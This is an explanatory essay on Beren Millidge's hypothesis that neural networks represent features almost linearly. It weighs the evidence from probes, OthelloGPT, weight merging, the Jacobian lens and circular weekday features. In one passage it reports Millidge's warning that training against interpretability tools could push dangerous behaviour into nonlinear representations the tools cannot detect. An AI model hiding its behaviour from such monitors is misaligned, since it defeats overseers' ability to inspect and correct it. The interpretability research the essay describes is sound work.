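# Beren Millidge's "secretly (almost) linear" hypothesis and the later evidence

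## What Millidge claimed in 2023

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge proposed the "secretly (almost) linear" hypothesis on 4 April 2023 in a blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, which he marked "Pretty speculative". He suggested that a neural network's internal record of what it has worked out about its input is close to a simple sum of parts, however complicated the computation. If he is right, people can read and alter what goes on inside a network with little more than vector addition. The hypothesis belongs to interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

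### Features, directions and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, researchers mostly study the residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these vectors, such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a sentence. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, and a feature lies along it if moving the activation vector that way represents more of the feature.

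Suppose that activations had only two numbers. Let the direction for "French" be u = (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "question" be v = (0.8, −0.6). Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. A sentence that is French to strength 2 and a question to strength 1 then has the activation

h = 2u + 1v = (1.2 + 0.8, 1.6 − 0.6) = (2, 1).

You can read a feature back by taking the dot product of h with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For French this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and for question 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Adding 3u to h gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises French to 5 and leaves question at 1. Subtracting 2u from h instead lowers French to 0 and also leaves question at 1. Reading a feature this way is called linear probing, adding a vector to change behaviour is called steering, and removing a direction is called concept erasure.

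*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if it has this form, a sum of feature directions each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The paper adds that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. Working out that a sentence is French may take any amount of nonlinear computation, and only the step from features to activation vector is linear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists some ways real networks differ from the example: directions drift across layers or languages, strengths saturate, and feature directions are rarely exactly perpendicular.

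Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. If a third feature, "about sport", lies along w = (1, 0), its dot product with h is 2 even though the sentence has nothing to do with sport. Such false readings are called interference. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a great many directions can be almost perpendicular, so each false reading is small and a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small networks that had to compress artificial features and then rebuild them. A purely linear network kept only as many features as it had dimensions. A network that ended in a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero, kept more when the features were sparse (few were active at once), because the ReLU filtered out the small false readings. Clean recovery therefore needed a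 nonlinear step, even though storage in these networks is linear by construction.

### The evidence in the post

Millidge wrote that networks are "(almost) completely secretly linear inside" and supported this with fifteen observations, most one line long, which he called circumstantial. He did not sort them, but they concern three different things, and how strongly each observation supports his claim depends on which of the three it concerns.

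Seven of Millidge's observations are about activations. Linear probes can extract a fair amount of information from them. Collin Burns had found a linear method that locates a direction for truth without labelled examples. The logit lens takes the residual stream partway through a transformer and applies the matrix that normally turns the last layer into word predictions. This already produces sensible words. Researchers could often remove a concept by erasing a linear subspace, and simple editing methods based on differences had some success. Linear maps could carry representations from one model to another, or from images to text. And people kept finding linear representations, sometimes by chance.

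In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A successful probe shows that a feature is linearly decodable, but it cannot show that later layers use the feature in that form, or at all. Erasure and editing do provide evidence about use, because the experimenter changes the activation and observes the output. Either kind of result covers one feature, at one layer of one model, on one dataset. Many successes therefore show that some features are directions, but they cannot show that nearly all are, because a search with linear tools does not identify the features it missed.

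Six observations are about weights, the parameters that training adjusts:

- ROME, a method for editing a fact in a language model, works by a rank-one change to a weight matrix.
- Users can add and mix LoRAs, which are compact weight updates from fine-tuning.
- Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion merge whole models by taking a weighted sum of their parameters.
- Models that people fine-tuned from the same starting point also merge.
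- A moving average over checkpoints, the snapshots saved during training, beats any single checkpoint.
- Task vectors, the differences between weights after and before fine-tuning, combine by addition.

The evidence from merging networks is the weaker half of his case, because weights and activations are different spaces. One commenter pointed out that the function a·sin(x) + b·cos(y) is linear in a and b but nonlinear in x and y. A network can likewise respond almost linearly to small changes in its parameters, whatever its features look like. If θ is the starting weights and δ is a small change to them, the output is approximately f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·δ, so the effects of two such changes approximately add. This is true of any smooth function close enough to the starting point. Successful merging could therefore show at most that the merged networks are in a well-behaved region of weight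 space.

ROME is a partial exception, because its success is some evidence about directions in activation space. Its rank-one edit replaces a matrix W with W + abᵀ, so an activation x now gives Wx + a(b·x). The edit therefore changes the output along a, in proportion to the component of x along b.

The last two observations concern systems other than language models. In the latent spaces of older image generators (variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks), moving in one direction added sunglasses to a face, and moving in another lengthened the hair. Linear methods also work fairly well in neuroscience. These observations are grounds for expecting linear codes elsewhere, but hardly evidence about language models. A variational autoencoder's training objective pulls its latent vectors towards a single smooth distribution, which favours interpolation by design, and no comparable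 pressure acts on a residual stream.

### Why networks might be linear

Millidge offered six explanations. The first was the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that the world has a set of good summaries that many different learners converge on. He suggested that most abstractions are linear and compositional, but added "why?" in brackets. A commenter tried to answer that question by analogy with physics. Energy and entropy are roughly additive over the parts of a large system because distant parts are nearly independent given a few shared variables. Good summaries of the world may be additive for the same reason. The commenter conceded that the approximation is very loose and the mathematics unfinished.

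Three of the explanations concern learning. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) may favour simple solutions, such as linear ones. Linear, compositional representations generalise and compress well, which matters more as datasets grow relative to the network. Strongly nonlinear functions are hard for SGD to learn, so designers have settled on architectures whose nonlinear parts, such as ReLU, are nearly linear.

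Millidge also offered an explanation based on neural tangent kernel (NTK) theory. As networks get wider, training changes each weight less, so a first-order expansion around the random initial weights describes the network more accurately. He suggested that if the representations are linear at the start, training might preserve that linearity.

Millidge's remaining explanation, which he called the failure case, is that people may be able to perceive only linear features. If so, they would find only linear features in networks and miss "all the massively nonlinear stuff", and the hypothesis would fail. He also warned that training models against interpretability tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations that the tools cannot detect. A commenter added that machine-learning researchers know linear algebra better than any other mathematics, so they tend to see everything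 as linear. None of the fifteen observations can rule out such a bias, since linear methods produced nearly all of them.

Another commenter gave perhaps the best argument for linearity, based on superposition. If a network stores many overlapping features, each one has to stay readable while others are active. Interference adds a small error in a linear code, but in a curved or quadratic code the effect of switching a feature on depends on which others are active, so small overlaps can do much more damage. The commenter suspected that a proof existed but did not have one. Millidge liked the idea but expected linear codes to go with generalisation, because a network that merely memorises its data can tune nonlinear boundaries around each example.

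### What the comments settled

Millidge crossposted the piece to the forum LessWrong, where readers pressed him on what was supposed to be linear. One proposed testing an image classifier f directly by computing f(kx) − kf(x) and f(x + y) − f(x) − f(y) over many images and checking whether the results are close to zero. The same reader called the circumstantial evidence "a big non sequitur" and the thesis "fundamentally wrong".

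Millidge replied that a linear map from input to output "is clearly false" and had never been his claim. He had already noted in a footnote to the post that a network that computed such a map would be an expensive linear regression. He was describing a network with a nonlinear encoder that turns the input x into a latent vector z, and a nonlinear decoder that turns z into the output y. Under his hypothesis, adding two latent vectors, or scaling one along some direction, should make the decoder produce an output with the corresponding features added or scaled.

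This rules out the proposed test. A transformer has no single z, but one can cut it at any layer and treat everything before the cut as the encoder and everything after it as the decoder. Any network can be cut this way, so the claim is only that adding and scaling activations at the cut adds and scales features in a sensible way. The charge of a non sequitur is still partly right. Evidence from probes and erasure does bear on z, but merging and checkpoint averaging operate on weights. Millidge wrote that the linearity of the latent space shows up in the weights too, but gave no argument for the link.

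Another commenter listed three papers as counter-evidence. In one of them, *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) removed gender from word and sentence representations with a linear method, so that a linear classifier should no longer find it. A nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy. They then built nonlinear erasers using kernels, functions that measure similarity in a larger implicit space. Each eraser protected against a classifier that used the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could recover the information. This is solid evidence that a linear subspace does not capture all the information about gender in the representation. However, classifiers trained separately from the network cannot show whether the network itself uses the remaining information.

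The NTK explanation held up worst. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compared a real network with its kernel approximations at telling dogs from horses. Test error fell as a power of the number of training images, with exponent 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinitely wide kernel and 0.185 for the kernel of the actual network at the start of training. Ten times the data thus halves the network's error but divides the kernels' errors by only about 1.6 and 1.5. The kernel also kept changing through most of training, although the theory assumes it stays fixed. A second commenter noted that intermediate neurons do not learn features in the kernel limit, which makes the theory an odd support for a thesis about learned features. Millidge agreed that the explanation was "bad in its specifics" and kept it only as a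 coarse picture. This weakens his case little, since his other explanations do not depend on it.

The remaining paper tests the claim about weights. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained some image classifiers on pictures with a small box whose position gave away the label, and others on pictures without the box. The first group came to rely on the box and the second on the object. Averaging the weights of the two kinds of network raised the error sharply, so no straight low-error path joined them. Millidge, who had not yet read the paper, suggested that symmetries might be the cause, because reordering a network's neurons doesn't change what it computes, and two networks may match once their neurons are in the same order. Lubana and colleagues had already tried matching the neurons and still found no straight path, although a curved one was easy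 to find. They also observe that ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves a network linearly connected to its starting point, so their result is compatible with merging networks fine-tuned from the same starting point, but not with merging arbitrary networks.

In response to the counter-evidence as a whole, Millidge conceded that networks must have "somewhat nonlinear representations as well". But he felt that they were probably "90% linear" in their features, a figure he called completely uncalibrated. He added that getting 90% of the way would still be massive progress.

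### Between the weak and the strong hypothesis

This family of claims is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. Millidge did not use the term, which was still rare. Lee and colleagues count 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak and a strong form in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the weak form, some or many of the features that networks use are directions. In the strong form, all or the vast majority are. Lee and colleagues use just "some" for the weak form and "all" for the strong form.

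Millidge's 90% claim falls between the claim that some features are directions and the claim that all are, and is much closer to the second. A single feature that is plainly not a direction would refute the claim about all features, but not his. A hundred working probes are enough to show that some features are directions, but they don't establish that 90% are. He also did not say whether the 90% was a share of all features, a share weighted by how often features occur, or the share of the network's behaviour that linear features explain. These three measures could give very different figures.

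"Linear" is also ambiguous. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah pointed out that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, had combined two ideas. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional, and the second is that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling, which multidimensional features can also do. Olah thought the additive property was much more important. Millidge writes of directions throughout his post, but his encoder and decoder picture depends on addition and scaling, so a multidimensional feature would conflict with his wording more than with his idea.

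His thesis breaks down into four claims, and they can fail separately:

1. Features are directions. Nearly everything a network represents lies along fixed directions in activation space, and the contributions add.
2. Weights combine linearly. People can add, average and subtract the parameters of trained networks and get roughly the mixture of abilities they would expect.
3. Linear methods give strong control. Millidge expected "quite a high level of control and understanding" from them alone, with internal lie detectors as one example. He thought superposition no obstacle here, because an optimiser searching for a useful direction deals with the overlaps by itself.
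4. Little stands in the way of understanding once someone solves superposition. This is the boldest of the four, and it needs more than linearity. Smith calls the missing premise monosemanticity: each direction must also stand for something that a person can understand in isolation. A direction that tracks a counter inside some internal procedure could be perfectly linear and still make no sense to anyone who did not already know the procedure.

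## The case that representations are close to linear

### The board inside OthelloGPT

The best evidence that features are directions comes from a network that at first looked like a counterexample. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which black and white take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they enclose. The network was trained to predict legal next moves without ever receiving the board, yet a small nonlinear classifier could read the state of every square from its residual stream. When Li and colleagues altered the activations until the classifier's output matched a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. Linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to use a nonlinear representation.

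In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda noticed neurons that fired on every other move. OthelloGPT plays both colours, so its next move depends on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then trained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty".

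| Probe | Accuracy at the worst layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The gap arises because a disc's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then m × p. If the network stores m along a direction u, a probe for black has to read along u on black's turns and along −u on white's turns. A linear probe reads along one fixed direction, so it can't do both, and over a whole game the two directions cancel. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is probably what the original one did.

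Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also tested whether the network uses these directions. They added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer and compared the network's predicted moves with those legal on the edited board. With the residual stream unchanged, the predictions contained 2.72 errors on average. Flipping a disc by vector addition reduced this to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated nonlinear method. Erasing a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

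The result is stronger evidence because the hypothesis had predicted it. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had pre-registered the prediction that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the original paper, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

Later work on the same network mostly strengthens the finding. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests for a second copy of the board by erasing the probe's directions from the activations and training a new linear probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three possible answers. This rules out a second linear copy, but not a nonlinear one like the gender information that remained in word representations after linear erasure.

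Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found shared structure among the 192 directions (64 squares times three states). Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each state and combines them by multiplication. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 57.5% of the parameters, and the ordinary linear probes could be computed from it. Every square-and-state pair still has its own direction, so the board's representation remains linear in Millidge's sense. But a list of directions leaves out how they are related, which matters for the claim that understanding would soon follow from linearity.

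OthelloGPT also shows that a probe can find information the network may not use. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer version of the network represented the board linearly, but editing that representation did not change the moves accordingly. A four-layer version did use it. Even the full network does not always need the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often settles on the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Othello is also a small, fully specified world, so success there is only modest evidence about language.

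### What "linear" means in the theory

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked what people mean when they call a concept linear. Park and colleagues distinguished three senses:

- **Subspace.** Pairs of words that differ only in the concept differ by parallel vectors. The step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen".
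- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept, for instance whether the next word will be French or English.
- **Intervention.** Adding a vector changes the concept. With the male-to-female vector added to the representation of "He is the", the model should predict "queen" where it would have predicted "king".

The vector that reads a concept (a probe) and the vector that changes it (a steering vector) must be adjusted differently when activations are rescaled. Suppose you multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10 and adjust the next layer's weights so that the network computes what it did before. A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), while a probe (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings, so the two are no longer parallel. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes from such cases that the hypothesis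 is a family of claims. An experiment that supports one of these claims may not support another.

Park and colleagues chose a way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, under which the three senses agree. Concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, should then be perpendicular. They found this pattern in the language model LLaMA 2 for gender, translation and capital cities, among others, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks because later work, noted in Lee and colleagues' survey, found that random vectors in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular too.

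The theory also covers only the last layer. It starts from the formula by which a language model picks its next word y after the text x:

P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x)ᵀ unemb(y))

Here emb(x) is the final activation and unemb(y) is the vector that scores the word y. The formula doesn't constrain earlier layers, but experiments usually find the clearest linear structure and the most effective interventions in the middle of the network. So the proof and most of the experiments support linearity in different layers, and neither establishes it in the layers the other covers. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

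In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) proved that if two models give identical scores to every output on every input, then under mild conditions an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the readouts have biases, converts one model's last-layer activations into the other's. A linear probe can therefore read anything from one model's last layer that a linear probe can read from the other's, even if the two networks arrange their coordinates differently. But linear probes do not always perform best. On a task about agreement between words, a probe that could also multiply two linear readings beat purely linear ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

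### Does the architecture force linearity?

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, February 2026) makes an argument that would extend linearity to every layer. It points out that much of a transformer communicates through linear maps. The part of attention that copies content between positions (the OV circuit) is a matrix multiplication, and so is the unembedding that produces word scores. Suppose such a component W reads a feature from the activation h. The reading is φ·(Wh) for some fixed vector φ, which equals w·h with w = Wᵀφ. Two texts with the same value of the feature must have the same w·h, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information the component reads therefore lies in the same subspace for all texts.

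The mathematics is correct, but it covers less than the conclusion suggests. Saurez and colleagues define a "communicable" feature as one that a linear interface can recover, so the theorem nearly restates its premise. It would be powerful if transformers read nearly all their features this way, but they don't have to. About half of a typical transformer's layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which multiply by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function and multiply by another matrix. The nonlinear probe in the OthelloGPT experiments had exactly this form and read "black" and "white" with up to 98.7% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes, so an MLP layer could do the same. Saurez and colleagues also leave out features that act through the nonlinear part of attention, which determines which tokens the model attends to.

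Their theorem gives a subspace, which can have more than one dimension. Under their bound, a feature with K values may need up to K − 1 dimensions. A yes-or-no feature therefore needs only one direction, but the days of the week could need up to six dimensions, which allows for circular features.

Their own experiment is consistent with this interpretation. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. With some random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in the circular pattern known from earlier work on such tasks, and the linear probe succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear output layer can learn a nonlinear code, but doesn't always do so. Ordinary transformers also process activations nonlinearly at every layer, so the experiment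 gives as much reason to doubt linearity in the middle layers as to expect it at the output.

Saurez and colleagues had more success with a prediction about words. If "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" express one feature, the activation for the word "France" should give the direction for both. Using these word directions, without any training, they sorted indirect descriptions in LLaMA 3 8B into six kinds of animal with 84% accuracy and into five countries with 83%, but into six emotions with only 52%. These figures come from the best of the model's many attention heads, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

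### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, from Millidge's list, assumes that middle layers use the same directions as the last layer, and its output in early layers is mostly gibberish. In 2026 Anthropic published a successor, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

It works by following small changes. If you nudge the activation h at layer ℓ and position t in a text, the final activations at that position and all later ones shift a little. For a small enough nudge the shift is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Anthropic's researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

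J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t

The method reads an activation h by computing softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)), where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, the researchers asked the model to choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the direction for its choice with the direction for another item. The new item then reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials.

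This is better evidence than a probe gives, because it concerns what activations cause. One matrix, averaged over a thousand unrelated prompts, largely worked on new ones, and large swaps largely had the effects that tiny changes predicted. This was true at least from about a third of the way through the network, while the readings from earlier layers are noise. Neither result was guaranteed, since any smooth network is linear under tiny changes and the derivative alone therefore proves little.

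However, the lens covers only a small part of the activation. Around 25 word directions are active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The lens also covers little of each concept vector, which is the average activation for a concept minus the average for others. A median of only 6–7% of these vectors' variance lay along the lens's directions. Yet swapping this small component brought the new item into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, so variance is evidently a poor guide to what matters for the answer.

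The researchers treat the other 90% as further feature directions that don't correspond to any single word, many of them for grammar and bookkeeping, but they assume this and do not test it. The Jacobian lens therefore supports linearity for the contents a model can put into words, and gives little evidence either way about the rest.

### Adding weights

Millidge's other body of evidence, the merging of networks, now has a separate explanation. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) studied task vectors in models that match images with text. They found that the vectors add up well when each one changes the network's output only on its own task's inputs, a property they call weight disentanglement. This property arises during pretraining, which fits the earlier finding that merging works for models fine-tuned from a common start and often fails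 otherwise. The explanation doesn't require linear activations, because weight disentanglement is a condition on outputs. For example, adding the vector for reading street signs must not change the network's answers about satellite photographs. A network could meet this condition with every feature on a curve, provided that neither edit interfered with the other.

### How much a successful probe proves

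Most of the case still rests on probes, and the most serious objection to it concerns them. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a large enough network will pass a linear probing test even if it has learned nothing. Some weighted sum of the random nonlinear functions in a wide layer will match almost any smooth quantity, so probe accuracy may reflect the width of the layer.

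Their remedy is to run the prediction backwards as well. Let f(x) be the activation for input x and z(x) the true factors behind the input, such as the position of an object. An ordinary probe predicts z from f. The reverse test predicts f from z and asks how much of the activation's variance this explains:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

W and μ are the best-fitting matrix and constant. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers: z, with variance 1, and a curved function of z that is uncorrelated with z and has variance 4. A probe can recover z perfectly from the first number. But a linear function of z predicts only 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 of the activation's variance, because the rest comes from the second number, which the probe doesn't use.

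Kutluozen and colleagues tried this in a simulation where they knew the true coordinates. They drew points from a square, passed each point's two coordinates through 256 fixed random cosine functions, and fed the results to two-layer networks. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to output the coordinates, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

| Network | Ordinary R² | Reverse R² |
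|---|---|---|
| Random weights | close to 1 from a width of about 100 | levels off near 0.2 |
| Trained, no weight decay (width 1,024) | 1.000 | 0.78 |
| Trained, weight decay (width 1,024) | 1.000 | 0.99 |

The probe cannot distinguish these networks. Only the two coordinates vary in the simulation, so the missing 80% in the random network must be curvature. Weight decay matters because it penalizes the large weights needed to read a faint direction, which pushes the network to store the coordinates along its strongest directions.

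They then tested pretrained vision models on drawn scenes in which they controlled the positions of four people and two animals. For the image model DINOv3, probes recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was 0.18, against 0.02 for the same architecture with random weights. Twelve position coordinates cannot explain all the variance in the activations, so a fairer measure is the share of the attainable maximum. In one of two drawing styles, this was 35% for the pretrained model and 5% for the random one. On photographs of faces, pretrained models reached 28–36% and random ones 7–11%. Probes trained on one drawing style kept some of their accuracy on the other. Their correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. Pretraining clearly adds linear structure, but the pretrained models are far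 less linear than the trained network in the simulation. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had better probe results but lower reverse scores.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested vision models but no language models, and their measure does not directly test Millidge's claim. In the simulation, any variance that the coordinates fail to predict linearly comes from curvature, but in a real image model it may come from other features, such as colour, texture or lighting, each of which could have its own direction. If a network stores thousands of features in superposition, any twelve of them will account for a small share of the variance, even if the code is completely linear. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underrates such features. A low reverse score therefore does not refute near-linearity, but their work does show that a successful linear probe is not enough to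 conclude that the network organises its activations along the probe's direction.

OthelloGPT holds up against this objection better than most examples. Its linear probe scored at most 37% on a network with random weights. That baseline is oddly weak, since always guessing the most likely state of each square scores 61.8%, so I put little weight on it. The interventions are much stronger support, because if a direction were readable only because the layer is wide, we wouldn't expect editing it to change the network's moves in the right way.

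### Making the claim precise enough to fail

OthelloGPT also exposes a way for the hypothesis to escape refutation. When linear probes for "black" and "white" failed, a change of feature rescued it. The interventions justified the change in that case, but without such a check a believer can blame any failure on the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues therefore propose in their September 2026 survey that every claim of linearity name its model, layer, feature and dataset, along with a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The feature y is linearly represented there if some W and b satisfy

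E[error(W·emb(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε

on average over the dataset. To claim that the network also uses the representation, one must specify an intervention and show that the output changes as it should. With the tolerance set at 1% error, "mine or yours" in the later layers of OthelloGPT passes both tests on ordinary games, and "black or white" fails the first. The board in the one-layer version is readable but fails the test of use.

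Linearity varies between features, even within one model, so a claim about it should name the feature. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single linear map can turn the activation for a subject into the activation for a related object, such as a country into its capital. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this tended to work for relations whose subject and object often appear together in the training data, and to fail for rarer ones, such as a company and its chief executive. Earlier work had found that models can recall both kinds of fact well, so missing knowledge alone doesn't explain the failures. Linearity correlates with frequency, but nobody has shown that frequency causes it.

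If common features are generally linear more often than rare ones, Millidge's guess that networks are 90% linear could be right or wrong depending on how features are counted. A network might be 90% linear when features are weighted by how often they occur, but well below that when every feature counts equally.

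## The case that many features are circles and curves

Features with only a few values fit easily on a direction, such as whether a disc in OthelloGPT is "mine" or "yours", or whether the next word is French or English. Days, ages and counts have many values in a definite order, and researchers keep finding that language models represent such values as points on circles, helices and twisting curves, which they call manifolds. The strongest case against directions is that several unrelated models form these curves and that moving an activation along one changes the model's answer to match the new position. In at least one well-studied task, a single direction would also have worked poorly.

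People often merge two objections to Millidge's hypothesis. The first is that a feature may need several dimensions, though such features can still be added and scaled. The second is that addition or scaling may not work for some features, in which case Millidge's picture of a latent space is wrong.

### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday) and place day k at

d_k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

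Each coordinate can be read out linearly, and the two together identify the day exactly. A linear classifier can also pick out any one day. The dot product with Tuesday's vector is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and lower for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Tuesday.

No single direction puts the days in order, because the values along any direction rise for part of the week and fall for the rest. Along the second coordinate, the values from Monday to Sunday are 0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78, which puts Monday between Thursday and Friday. There is also no fixed vector for "one day later", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday. Each step is a rotation by about 51 degrees, but a rotation is still a linear map, so one matrix can move every day forward by one.

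Straight-line interpolation between points on the circle works poorly. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday points in the right direction, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but lies only cos(3π/7) ≈ 0.22 from the centre. Its dot product is 0.20 with Tuesday and Wednesday, and 0.05 with Monday and Thursday. A point at the same angle on the circle has dot products of 0.90 and 0.22. Interpolation therefore shrinks the gap between the two pairs of days from 0.68 to 0.15, a margin that interference from other features could easily swamp in a real network.

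### Circles inside language models

Latitude and longitude also take two numbers, but a network could store them as two independent directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a way to tell such cases from true multidimensional features. Take a feature with several dimensions, and rotate and shift it in any way you like before splitting it into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some rotation makes one of these true:

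- **Separable.** The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be like this.
- **Mixture.** The feature combines cases that never occur together, and in one of them b is always zero. Breeds of dog might be like this, with one direction per breed and only one active at a time.

If no rotation achieves either, the feature is irreducible. On the weekday circle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible days, so the coordinates are strongly dependent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that.

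Real activations meet such conditions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues measured degrees of irreducibility. For the weekdays in GPT-2, the two parts shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation. The narrow band containing the most points held 48% of them, which is less than in most groups but not negligible.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An SAE learns many directions around a circle, each close to its neighbours. Two directions would span the circle's plane, but both would have to be active for most points, and training penalises using more directions at once. The researchers grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

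Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years in GPT-2, all in the right order, and circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekday, month and year circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers could not explain why they had found so few other interpretable multidimensional features.

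The test of whether models use the circles had 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 such as "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having a circle does not mean that a model can calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues trained a probe that maps the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a unit circle. They moved that point to another day's position, replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts, and ran the remaining layers. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as effectively as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word.

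At layer 8 of Mistral, editing with the circular probe left the new weekday's logit 2.58 above the old one's. Editing in the plane that the SAE had found without labels gave a lead of 2.01. At layer 6, the layer-8 probe had no useful effect, but the SAE's plane still gave a lead of 2.32. The circle is therefore unlikely to be merely an artefact of fitting a circular probe.

Numbers have a similar geometry. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes earlier work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that three mid-sized language models represent integers on a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. By replacing activations, they confirmed that the helix plays a part in addition and subtraction.

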